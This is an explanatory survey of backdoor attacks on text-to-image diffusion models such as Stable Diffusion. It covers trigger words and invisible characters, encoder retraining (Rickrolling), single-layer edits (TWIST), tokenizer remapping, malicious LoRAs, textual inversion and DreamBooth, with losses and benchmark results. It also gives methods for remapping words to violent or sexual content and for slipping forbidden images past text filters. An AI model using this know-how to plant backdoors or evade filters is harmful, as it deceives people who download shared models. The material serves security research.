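# How backdoor trigger words take on the meaning of target concepts in text-to-image models

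## What is a backdoored text-to-image model, and how does a word normally shape a picture?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. A backdoored model works normally unless the prompt contains a particular character, word or phrase, in which case it draws something an attacker chose beforehand. Researchers have mostly studied these backdoors in Stable Diffusion, a family of models whose weights anyone can download.

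*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple case. Given the prompt "A dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella", an altered copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 correctly draws a dog in an umbrella. If the prompt starts with a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen, the same model draws a cat in an umbrella. The two prompts look identical to a person, but the invisible character adds a symbol to the model's input.

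In a variation on this case, putting the invisible character in front of "puppy" produces a kitten, although "puppy" never appeared in the backdoor training. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the backdoor works on meaning and does more than swap one word for another. They support this with example pictures, which are weak evidence for a general claim, but the result raises the question of what the character has come to represent inside the model.

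The trigger is the character, word or phrase that activates a backdoor, here the zero-width space. The target is whatever the attacker wants in the picture, here a cat. A benign prompt is one without the trigger. The altered model has to perform like a clean one on benign prompts, since users would soon stop using a model that draws badly.

### From prompt to text embedding

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, a denoiser guided by those vectors produces a compressed picture, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the text encoder is a pretrained CLIP ViT-L/14, which the developers kept fixed while training the denoiser. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for text and one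 for images, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. For example, "diffusion" splits into "dif" and "fusion". As Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *STEDiff*, the tokenizer then puts a start token in front and an end token behind, and repeats the end token as padding until the sequence fills 77 positions. The prompt "a man riding a bicycle" therefore takes up five positions, the start token one, and end tokens the other 71. Each token has its own input vector, stored as a row in a lookup table. The encoder adds a second vector to it for the token's position.

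The encoder's layers then mix information between positions, but a causal mask stops each position from drawing on later ones. The output vector for the fifth word therefore reflects that word and the four before it. The 77 output vectors make up the text embedding.

This mixing has visible effects. In *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024) wrote 400 prompts of the form "a cat and a dog", taking the animals from a list of 17. Stable Diffusion drew only the first-named animal in 46% of the images and only the second-named in 20%. When they swapped the names, the advantage moved to the other animal. When they blanked out the vectors of all five words, leaving only the start, end and padding positions, just 4% of the images showed neither animal. Blanking out the part of the prompt that named one animal had a larger effect, with the other animal appearing alone in 82%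 or 89% of the images, depending on which name they removed. So a word's own position influences the picture most, but later positions carry a weaker copy of its content.

The padding can carry content because CLIP's text encoder has no padding mask, which is normally used to keep filler positions empty (*Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2024). Zhang and colleagues found that a single end token was enough to produce an image similar to the one from the full prompt. But *Padding Tone* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 and FLUX, a newer family of models, make little or no use of padding, so such findings from one version need to be checked on the next.

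A trigger's position in the prompt determines which vectors it can affect. A character at the very front affects the vector at every later position. For example, the vector for "dog" changes slightly when a zero-width space precedes it, even in an encoder with no backdoor. A character at the end of the prompt can affect only the vectors at its own position and in the padding.

### From text embedding to picture

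The denoiser works on a compressed picture called a latent. In Stable Diffusion 1 the compression shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so that 512 by 512 pixels in three colours become a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, a 48th of the original data. To train the denoiser, the developers take a latent $z$ of a captioned picture, pick a random time step $t$, and mix in random noise $\epsilon$:

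$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $t$ grows, so a late time step means an almost pure haze. The denoiser has to guess the noise, and training minimises its squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser with weights $\theta$, $c$ is the text embedding of the caption, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures, captions, noise samples and time steps. The formula has no term for what words mean. The model learns the effect of "dog" because a caption containing the word makes the noise in a picture of a dog easier to predict. The formula also has no term for whether a caption matches its picture, so a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog changes the weights by the same process.

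The text reaches the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. (The time step takes another road: as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes, the network adds it in separate residual blocks.) Each cross-attention layer computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

with $Q = XW_Q$, $K = CW_K$ and $V = CW_V$. The matrix $X$ holds the denoiser's current features, one row for each of the $h \times w$ positions in the image, and $C$ is the text embedding $c$ written as a matrix, with one row for each of the $n = 77$ token positions. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, the query, key and value projections. In the notation of *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), $Q$ has $hw$ rows, $K$ and $V$ have $n$ rows, and all of them have $d$ columns.

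The product $QK^\top$ gives one score for every pairing of an image position with a token. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns each image position's 77 scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each image position then receives the weighted average of the value vectors. Roughly speaking, a token's key determines where in the picture it has influence, and its value determines what it contributes there. Changing only the value vector for "dog" would give the same patch of the image different content.

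A token's attention map is its weights laid out as an $h \times w$ grid. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) shows these maps for the prompt "car" at several stages of generation, and they highlight the region where the car is forming.

To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, has the denoiser predict the noise, removes part of it and repeats. CompVis used 50 such steps in its own evaluation. The queries change at each step along with the picture. The keys and values stay the same throughout, because they depend only on the text embedding and fixed weights. At every step the software also computes a second prediction with an empty prompt, written $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

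$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr)$$

The model card's sample code sets the guidance scale $s$ to 7.5, which multiplies the text's contribution, including that of a trigger, by 7.5. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels.

### Triggers and targets

Besides invisible characters, published attacks have used look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "o" in place of the Latin one, and ordinary phrases such as "latte coffee". *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) separates triggers that need a new token, written "[V]", from triggers built from tokens the model already has, such as "beautiful car". This distinction matters for what follows because a new token starts without a meaning, while "beautiful" already has one.

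For targets, the usual reference is a benchmark that runs nine attacks and four defences under common conditions, by Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*. They distinguish five types:

- a fixed image, which appears whatever else the prompt asks for;
- an image patch, a set pattern of pixels stamped on an otherwise normal picture;
- object replacement, such as a cat for a dog;
- object addition, such as a zebra beside the dog, or three dogs for one;
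- an added style, such as black-and-white photography.

*Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorts targets by the part of the prompt that the attack overrides: the whole prompt, an object, the style, or the action that links two figures. A trigger has to do different things for different types of target. It doesn't need the rest of the prompt to produce a patch, but to turn "a dog on a bench" into a cat on a bench, it has to act on "dog" without affecting "bench".

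### Who could plant a backdoor

According to Truong, Dang and Le (2024) in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, these models are exposed to attack because developers gather training data from open sources and anyone can upload a finished model to a public platform. The weakest attacker can add pictures with false captions to the training data but cannot change the training procedure. Lin and colleagues tested one attack of this kind. Its target, an image patch, appeared in only 34% of the triggered images, and the model's ordinary pictures became much worse. An attack that also controlled the training reached 99.6%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the data-only method looked better in earlier tests because those used short template captions instead of realistic prompts.

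Zhai and colleagues consider two more powerful attackers: an outside firm that a customer pays to train a model, and someone who publishes a pre-trained model for others to adapt. An attacker may also supply only part of a model. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders and FLUX has two. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can retrain one or more of these encoders but has no access to anything else.

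The publisher of a LoRA needs to hand over even less. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA* for adapting large language models cheaply. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ and learns only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The user downloads $A$ and $B$ and adds their product to a model already on the computer. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, list an ordinary LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 11 million parameters, against 860 million for the base model. People share these files in large numbers. When the model-sharing site Hugging Face examined 10,000 image-generation checkpoints in June 2026, more than 70% were LoRA-based, a figure that Liu and Zhang (2026) cite in *TokenScanner*. In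 the scenario of Lyu and colleagues, a user downloads an attractive LoRA for drawing cars, and it works as advertised until the prompt contains "cool car", which produces a cat.

A user could easily type the trigger "cool car" by chance, but is unlikely to type an invisible zero-width space, so an attacker needs another way to get that trigger into the prompt. Users copy prompts from strangers, and tools that rewrite prompts can insert characters without showing them. Sometimes the attacker types the trigger, for example to get a forbidden image past a filter that reads only the visible text. A company can also use a backdoor legitimately, by planting one in its own model as a watermark and later using the trigger to prove ownership.

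### Measuring success and damage

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts whose images show the target. A second measure, the target CLIP score, is the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vector for the generated image and its vector for a text that describes the target. The benign CLIP score is calculated the same way, using benign prompts and the images generated from them.

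Side effects have to be measured separately. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones, using features from an image-recognition network, and a lower value is better. In experiments by Zhai and colleagues, the clean model scored 12.97 and the backdoored ones between 12.75 and 13.44, so by this measure the backdoors did almost no harm. But FID summarises thousands of pictures, so damage confined to a few words would barely change it. A more direct method is to give the clean and altered models the same benign prompt and starting noise, then use LPIPS to measure the perceived difference between the two resulting images.

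Lin and colleagues also measure a preservation rate. The language model GPT-4o lists everything in the prompt that the attack should leave unchanged, then checks the image for each item. The table gives their results for five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that all aim to replace a dog with a cat.

| Attack | What it changes | Success rate (GPT-4o) | Preservation rate | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
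| Rickrolling | text encoder | 96.8% | 5.5% | 0.175 | 19.3 |
| Textual inversion | one token's input vector | 88.7% | 30.3% | 0.006 | 18.4 |
| EvilEdit | cross-attention weights | 61.1% | 85.3% | 0.178 | 17.7 |
| DreamBooth | denoiser, from six images | 51.3% | 60.2% | 0.588 | 38.3 |
| BadT2I | denoiser | 40.3% | 82.2% | 0.213 | 18.0 |

The two attacks that most reliably produce a cat also lose most of the rest of the scene. This is partly by design, because the version of Rickrolling in the table is meant to override the whole prompt, so its attacker wants a low preservation rate. The other four attacks can be compared more fairly, and among them the one with the highest success rate also has the lowest preservation rate.

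Success rates from different papers do not compare well, so a gap between two attacks is meaningful only when one team has measured both in the same way. On this same task, EvilEdit scored 37.1% with an image classifier as the judge and 61.1% with GPT-4o. Lyu and colleagues report 98.3% for the same method, using their own test cases and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

### Where the link can sit

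An attacker can tie a trigger to its target at several places between prompt and picture. The earliest is the token's input vector, which is a single row of the lookup table. Changing that row should not affect prompts without the token, and the tiny LPIPS value for textual inversion supports this. The next place is the text encoder's weights. Every prompt passes through them, so the attacker has to train the encoder to keep its old output for benign prompts while changing it for triggered ones. A backdoor in either place is an encoder-side backdoor. The denoiser is clean, and it draws a cat because the text embedding it receives already resembles that of a prompt about a cat.

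In a denoiser-side backdoor, the text embedding is the same one a clean model would compute, including the faint trace of the trigger, but altered weights in the denoiser give that trace a new effect. The key and value projections are the natural place for this change because in Stable Diffusion 1 they are the only matrices in the denoiser that multiply the text embedding directly. The rest of the denoiser processes only image features, but it can still store part of the link between trigger and target by producing a different picture from the same keys and values. A LoRA can change several of these places at once, and the one Lyu and colleagues built changes both the text encoder and the denoiser.

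## How does retraining the text encoder give a trigger the target's meaning?

*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) describes the attack listed as Rickrolling in the table above. The attack plants a backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by retraining its CLIP text encoder, without changing the denoiser or the decoder. In the paper's first example, the prompt asks for boats on a lake, but replacing one Latin "o" with a Cyrillic "o" produces a picture of Rick Astley.

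One reason for using look-alike letters as triggers was an earlier finding that a single non-Latin character can bias the images an untampered model generates. The Cyrillic "o" therefore already has faint associations, and retraining adds a much stronger one that the attacker chooses.

### A student encoder and its teacher

The method starts with two identical copies of the encoder, a teacher and a student. Training updates only the student, which the attacker later publishes in place of the original encoder. Training requires captions but no pictures, because the teacher can supply the correct embedding for any text.

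The training loss has two terms. Write $E$ for the teacher, $\tilde E$ for the student, and $d$ for a measure of distance between two embeddings. The utility loss covers a batch $X'$ of benign captions:

$$L_{\text{utility}} = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w \in X'} d\bigl(E(w),\, \tilde E(w)\bigr)$$

It is lowest when the student gives every benign caption the same embedding as the teacher. The backdoor loss covers a second batch $X$, into which the attacker has inserted the trigger:

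$$L_{\text{backdoor}} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v \in X} d\bigl(E(y_v),\, \tilde E(v \oplus \tau)\bigr)$$

Here $v \oplus \tau$ is the caption $v$ with the trigger $\tau$ in it, and $y_v$ is the text whose meaning the triggered caption should take on. The student reads the triggered caption, while the teacher reads an ordinary description of the target. The loss is lowest when both produce the same embedding. Training minimises the weighted sum

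$$L = L_{\text{utility}} + \beta\, L_{\text{backdoor}}$$

with $\beta = 0.1$ in the main experiments. For $d$, Struppek and colleagues used the negative cosine similarity, which depends only on the directions of the two embeddings and ignores their lengths. Squared error, which also compares lengths, gave nearly the same results.

### Replacing the whole prompt or changing one attribute

The attack has two variants, which differ in the text $y_v$ that the teacher encodes. In a target prompt attack, this text is always the same, for example "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". During training, the trigger replaces every Latin "o" in the caption, and the student has to match the teacher's embedding of the target text whatever the caption describes. It therefore has to learn to associate the trigger with that text and ignore the rest of the prompt.

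In a target attribute attack, the trigger replaces a single letter, and $y_v$ is the original caption with the attribute in place of the word containing the trigger. Suppose the attribute is "black and white photo" and the trigger is a Cyrillic letter in the last word of "a dog in the snow". The teacher then receives "a dog in the black and white photo", and the student learns to keep the dog and add the style. Since the word containing the trigger loses its own meaning, it makes sense for an attacker to put the trigger in an extra keyword at the end of the prompt, as Struppek and colleagues did in their style examples.

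In the second variant, the attribute attack, the trigger works more like an ordinary word. Adding "watercolor" to a prompt gives a dog or a boat the same style without removing it from the picture, and the trigger must likewise add its attribute while keeping the subject. The experiments tested 35 attributes, including painting styles, "wearing a hat" and "with a dragon tattoo".

Whole words can also serve as triggers. Struppek and colleagues tied "male" to added attributes and made the names of some politicians produce other people. They also used the method to suppress nudity by mapping words associated with it to an empty text. This affected only the chosen words, so a prompt about taking a shower could still produce a nude image.

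### How well the retraining works

The captions came from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of captioned images from the web. A target prompt attack took 100 training steps, each with 128 benign captions and 32 triggered ones, for a total of 3,200 triggered captions. Using more triggered captions didn't improve the results. Attribute attacks took 200 steps. Even with 64 triggered captions per step, planting one target prompt backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics processor.

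Struppek and colleagues varied $\beta$ to see what each loss term contributes, then tested the resulting encoders on captions from another dataset. Each row of the table below is an average over five encoders with five different target prompts. The last column gives the share of photographs that CLIP's image encoder labels correctly when paired with the retrained text encoder, which tests whether the text encoder still processes ordinary words correctly.

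| Weight $\beta$ | Similarity of triggered prompts to the target | Similarity of benign prompts to their old embedding | CLIP score of triggered images for the target | Photographs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 0.22 | 1.00 | – | 69.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 19.0 | 69.3% |
| 0.005 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 28.0 | 69.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 29.6 | 69.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 30.8 | 69.2% |
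| 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 31.5 | 69.0% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 32.1 | 8.8% |
| No utility loss | 0.99 | 0.27 | 29.1 | 2.2% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the similarity between triggered prompts and the target rises from 0.22 to 0.89, while benign prompts hardly move. For comparison, when Struppek and colleagues typed target prompts into the clean model, its pictures had a CLIP score of 30.3. The triggered pictures therefore matched the target about as well as pictures from someone who had openly asked for it. (The comparison is rough, because the clean score covers 35 target prompts and the others only five.)

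The pictures already followed the target fairly well when the two embeddings had a similarity of 0.71 to 0.77, so the denoiser can draw the target when the embeddings are close but not identical.

Without the utility loss, triggered prompts matched the target almost perfectly, but the encoder was useless for anything else, probably because the student had learned to output something like the target's embedding for nearly every text. If so, adding the trigger character to a prompt would make no difference. The utility loss is usually described as a way to keep the attack hidden, but it also confines the target's meaning to prompts that contain the trigger.

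The similarity of 0.98 for benign prompts is an average over many captions, so it can hide larger shifts in some of them. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) reports that this kind of retraining also shifts benign prompts whose subject is related to the target.

The choice of trigger character mattered very little. Greek, Korean and Armenian letters that resemble an "o" all reached a similarity of 0.90, so any faint associations they had beforehand had little effect on the training. The target mattered more. When the targets were long, detailed art prompts, the similarity was considerably lower, although the pictures still followed the prompts.

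One encoder can hold many backdoors. Struppek and colleagues planted up to 32, each with its own trigger character and target. For target prompt attacks, the triggered embeddings became less tightly clustered as the number of backdoors grew, but even with 32 the images reliably showed the right target. The encoder lost only a little accuracy on photographs, and its FID improved, which surprised the researchers. For attribute attacks, the measurements stayed about the same regardless of the number of backdoors.

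Attribute attacks sometimes failed to change a celebrity's appearance. Target prompt attacks sometimes left traces of the original scene, particularly when the trigger was in an added keyword. In some prompts, removing these traces took more than one Cyrillic letter.

The causal mask probably explains these traces, since the trigger cannot change the vectors of the words before it and the utility loss keeps those vectors close to their old values. Even so, a trigger at the very end of a prompt can be enough. Struppek and colleagues also placed emoji triggers there and got the target pictures, which fits the earlier finding about the single end token.

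### Why the trigger and target share an embedding here

Rickrolling is the clearest case of a trigger taking on a target's representation, because its training optimises for this directly. If the student's embedding of the triggered prompt equals the teacher's embedding of the target prompt, the keys and values in every cross-attention layer are also equal. The denoiser then produces the same image for both prompts from the same starting noise, without having to learn anything about the trigger.

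A test without a denoiser supports this. Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 backdoors into a search tool that finds existing web images whose CLIP vectors are close to the query's. They searched 32 times for "A boat on a lake, oil painting", changing only the trigger character in the query. The tool returned images close to the 32 target prompts. The target's meaning was therefore already in the encoder's output, so any program that uses the encoder will pick it up.

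They also mapped the embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other. Each group of triggered prompts formed a cluster that included its target prompt. The similarities in the table are better evidence because, as they warn, the map makes triggered and benign prompts look more cleanly separated than they are.

In a target prompt attack, however, the whole prompt takes on the target's embedding, although the trigger is just one character in it. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines how this happens. The encoder's self-attention layers mix information between positions by taking weighted averages. In a clean encoder, most of the weight goes to the start token, which holds no information about the prompt because nothing comes before it. In a backdoored encoder given the prompt "zzzz a man with glasses", where "zzzz" is the trigger,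 most of the weight goes to "zzzz". The later words then receive mostly the trigger's content and keep little of their own.

As a result, the output vectors within a triggered prompt become alike. Wang and colleagues compared 375 benign and 375 triggered prompts and found that the average similarity between vectors in a triggered prompt was typically about 0.8, well above the values for benign prompts. They saw the same difference in CLIP and in two other families of text encoders. During training, attention shifted and similarity grew at nearly the same time. They also proved that concentrating attention more strongly on one token raises the similarity, under assumptions about the sizes of the encoder's internal products.

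This is good evidence about triggers that override the prompt, the only kind Wang and colleagues studied, but it probably describes attribute attacks less well. If the vectors for "dog" and "snow" became nearly the same as the trigger's, the encoder could not keep the dog and the snow while changing the style.

An attacker can also retrain an encoder without specifying a target embedding. In *BAGM*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP and T5 encoders on 250 pictures for each of three brands, so that "coffee" would produce a Starbucks cup and "burger" a McDonald's burger. The trigger keeps its ordinary meaning and acquires a narrower one. When such an attack succeeds, the encoder's output for the trigger leads to the brand, but "coffee" and "Starbucks coffee" do not necessarily have the same embedding, because the training never compared them.

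### Models with several text encoders

Stable Diffusion 1 has a single text encoder, so an attacker who retrains it controls everything the denoiser receives about the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 has three, and if an attacker retrains only one, the other two still encode the original scene. Chen and colleagues used this to find out which encoders matter for which kind of target.

The three encoders differ greatly in size. CLIP-L, the type used in Stable Diffusion 1, has 123 million parameters. CLIP-G has 695 million, and T5-XXL, the encoder half of a language model, has about 4.8 billion. Chen and colleagues retrained each one separately with the same two losses as Struppek and colleagues. They then generated pictures with all seven combinations of retrained and clean encoders that included at least one retrained encoder.

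The tests covered all four target types and always used a Cyrillic "o" as the trigger. The trigger replaced the whole prompt with another, such as "A white teapot"; turned a dog into a cat, a bird, a cup, a banana or sunglasses; added a style; or changed "pointing" into "holding", "touching" or "kissing". The table shows the smallest set of encoders that did as well, or very nearly as well, as all three.

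| Target | Encoders needed | Success, all three retrained | Success, only those needed | Success with LoRA | LoRA parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | CLIP-L, CLIP-G, T5-XXL | 97.8% | 97.8% | 99% | 11.4 million |
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 100% | 99% | 6.3 million |
| Style | CLIP-L, CLIP-G | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 8.1 million |
| Action | CLIP-L, CLIP-G | 76% | 76% | 77% | 8.1 million |

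Retraining CLIP-G was enough to swap objects, even though the other two encoders still had "dog" in their output. T5-XXL holds about 85% of the encoder parameters, but leaving it clean did not prevent the swap. When the attacker wanted to replace the whole prompt, retraining only the two CLIP encoders gave a 70% success rate, and retraining T5-XXL as well raised it to 98%.

Stable Diffusion 3 seems to rely mainly on the CLIP encoders for an object's identity and a picture's style, while T5-XXL seems to carry enough of the full description to preserve the original scene. The success rates for objects have a weakness, because an image classifier checked only whether the target was present, not whether the dog was gone. A picture with both a cat and a dog could therefore count as a success.

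Triggers for actions never succeeded more than 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the relation between two figures depends partly on the denoiser, so changing the text embedding can't fully control it. Their CLIP scores suggest another possible explanation. Triggered pictures scored between 22.97 and 23.19 for the target action, and the clean model's reference score was 23.18. If that reference comes from pictures of the target prompt itself, as its high value suggests, the trigger worked about as well as naming the action in the prompt. The failures would then reflect how well the model draws a person kissing an animal, or how well the automatic judge recognises it. CLIP scores measure such relations only crudely, so the cause remains uncertain.

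LoRA can backdoor an encoder with only a small add-on. The add-ons that Chen and colleagues trained were between 0.11% and 0.2% of the parameters in all three encoders together. The add-on for objects was 0.9% of the parameters in CLIP-G alone. It worked as well as full retraining, and benign pictures stayed about as good as before. The method also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where 1.74 million parameters were enough to swap an object in every test picture.

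It is not very surprising that so few parameters are enough, because the encoder can already produce the embedding of a cat. Training only has to make it produce that embedding in response to a new character.

### Editing one layer

If the change can be this small, an attacker might calculate it directly instead of retraining the encoder. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing a single matrix in the text encoder. Besides self-attention, each encoder layer contains a small network called an MLP, which processes every token position separately. Earlier research on language models found that some MLP layers work roughly like a lookup table, in which a certain input pattern (the key) leads to a certain output (the value). The matrix change in *TWIST* adds one entry to this table.

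Let $W$ be the matrix, $k$ a vector that represents the trigger at that layer, and $a$ the change the attacker wants in the output. The edited matrix is

$$W' = W + a k^\top$$

and for an input $x$ it gives

$$W'x = Wx + (k \cdot x)\,a$$

When the input resembles the trigger, $k \cdot x$ is large and the layer adds a large multiple of $a$ to its output. For unrelated words, $k \cdot x$ should be close to zero, so the output hardly changes. To get $k$, Li and colleagues average the layer's inputs for the trigger across several short phrases and scale the result to length one. They find $a$ by minimising the squared distance between the edited encoder's embedding of the trigger and a clean encoder's embedding of the target, plus a penalty on large changes. The aim is the same as in Rickrolling, but the search is limited to one vector in one layer.

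The edit takes 25 seconds and uses no training captions beyond those short phrases. In four object swaps on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including dog to cat and cake to pizza, it succeeded in 91.0% of the pictures on average, about the same as Rickrolling's 90.35%. It did slightly less damage to benign pictures, raising the FID by 0.37 compared with 1.03 for Rickrolling. The gap in success was much larger on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the edit turned dogs into cats in 98% of the pictures and Rickrolling did so in none. With five backdoors in one encoder, the edit still succeeded 91.6% of the time. In a t-SNE map, the edited encoder's embeddings of "dog" overlapped with a clean encoder's embeddings of "cat", far from where "dog" had been.

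Li and colleagues tried the edit in layers 3 to 11 and got the best results in layer 7. This suggests that layer 7 is a good place for this type of edit, but it doesn't establish their broader conclusion that the layer is a bottleneck where CLIP aligns language with images. An edit near the output could fail simply because few self-attention layers remain to pass the change on to later positions, wherever the encoder stores its knowledge of cats.

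They also tested FLUX, which has a CLIP encoder and a T5 encoder. Editing only the T5 encoder turned dogs into cats in 95% of the pictures, though benign pictures became somewhat worse. In Stable Diffusion 3, by contrast, the CLIP encoder was the one that mattered for objects. The difference probably comes from how each model uses its encoders. According to Li and colleagues, FLUX takes one overall summary of the prompt from CLIP and the detailed sequence of vectors from T5. So which encoder carries an object's meaning depends on which vectors the denoiser learned to rely on.

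### Changing the tokenizer

An attacker can get the same result before the encoder runs, by changing the tokenizer. The tokenizer gives each token a number, which determines the row of the lookup table that the encoder reads. If the attacker gives "toy" the number that belongs to "bloody", the encoder receives the same input for both words.

One version of the attack by Vice and colleagues works on the tokenizer. When the trigger's number appears, extra code puts the target's number before it, after it or in its place. *Weaponizing Tokens* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents its attack as the first on the tokenizer of a text-to-image model, although Vice and colleagues had published theirs two years earlier. The 2025 attack needs no extra code. It changes the trigger's entry in the tokenizer's dictionary and leaves all the weights of the encoder and denoiser unchanged.

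He and colleagues remapped 200 common words to violent or sexual ones in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained a language model to suggest replacements that would lead to harmful pictures and still fit the sentence. An image classifier classified 96.87% of the triggered pictures as harmful. On benign prompts, the FID and CLIP scores were identical to those of the clean model, because a prompt without a remapped word goes through the same calculation as before. They also used the method to protect privacy, by remapping celebrities' names to general words such as "white" and "girl". This lowered a face-recognition measure of resemblance to the real person from 0.316 to 0.021.

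Remapping gives the trigger the target's full meaning, but in a rather trivial sense, because the encoder no longer receives the word "toy" and has learned nothing about it. The attacker can only use targets that existing tokens can describe, and anyone who compares the dictionary with the original file can find the change. Textual inversion removes the restriction on targets by learning a new input vector for the trigger from a few pictures.

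## What can a trigger learn from a handful of images?

Personalization means teaching a model to draw something that no ordinary word names, such as the user's own cat. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced a personalization method called textual inversion, and *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposed a second method in the same month. Both typically use three to five pictures. An attacker can turn either into a backdoor by supplying pictures that don't match their captions.

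### Textual inversion: learning one vector

Textual inversion adds a new token to the dictionary, written $S_*$, with its own input vector $v$. Each of the user's pictures gets a caption such as "A photo of $S_*$". Training then minimises the usual denoising loss, but only $v$ can change:

$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{z,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y,v)) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

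Here $c(y,v)$ is the text embedding of the caption $y$ when $S_*$ has the input vector $v$. Gal and colleagues started $v$ at the vector of a rough description, such as "cat" or "sculpture".

Since all the weights stay fixed, the learned vector can only lead to pictures that the model could already have drawn with the right input. In the experiments, single vectors still captured the colour pattern of a teapot, a skull-shaped mug that is hard to describe in words, and the styles of particular artists. The new token also worked in sentences, so the model could draw a learned bowl with food in it. The model could blend two learned tokens in one picture but failed to place two learned objects side by side, perhaps because each training picture had centred on a single object.

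The method was weak at reproducing precise shapes. Measured with CLIP, the generated pictures were about as similar to the training pictures as the training pictures were to each other, but Gal and colleagues warn that CLIP is not very sensitive to shape.

They also found that vectors farther from those of existing words reproduced the object in more detail, but the model then followed the rest of the prompt less closely, so the object was harder to place in new scenes. Using two or three vectors for one object did not reproduce it any better and made it harder to edit. For a backdoor, this suggests that a trigger that reproduces its target exactly will tend to displace the rest of the scene, which fits textual inversion's low preservation rate (30.3%) in the benchmark above.

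### DreamBooth: changing the weights

DreamBooth keeps the dictionary as it is and trains the network instead. Its captions combine a rare token, written "[V]", with a word for the general class, as in "a [V] dog". The class word provides a starting point, because the model can already generate dogs in different poses and from behind. Training ties the rare token to whatever distinguishes the dog in the images from other dogs.

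Ruiz and colleagues found that ordinary words such as "unique" worked less well as identifiers, because the model first has to separate the word from its old meaning. Random strings had a similar problem, because the tokenizer may split them into single letters, which already have strong associations.

Changing the weights can also damage the class word. If the model sees only one dog during training, "a dog" gradually comes to mean that dog, an effect known as language drift. To prevent this, Ruiz and colleagues had the original model draw about a thousand pictures of "a dog" and added them to the training. In the notation used above, and leaving out weights that depend on the time step, the loss becomes

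$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'},t',c')-\epsilon'\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $z$ and $c$ belong to the user's pictures and "a [V] dog", and $z'$ and $c'$ to the model's own pictures and "a dog". The second term is called the prior-preservation loss. In tests on 15 subjects, it reduced the similarity between ordinary members of the class and the user's subject from 0.664 to 0.493, at a small cost in how well the model reproduced the subject.

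DreamBooth can store more detail than textual inversion because it changes what the model is able to draw. In one comparison using Stable Diffusion for both methods, volunteers judged which picture better preserved the subject's identity, choosing DreamBooth in 68% of cases and textual inversion in 22%. But DreamBooth sometimes copied the backgrounds of the training pictures, and a backpack changed colour with its surroundings.

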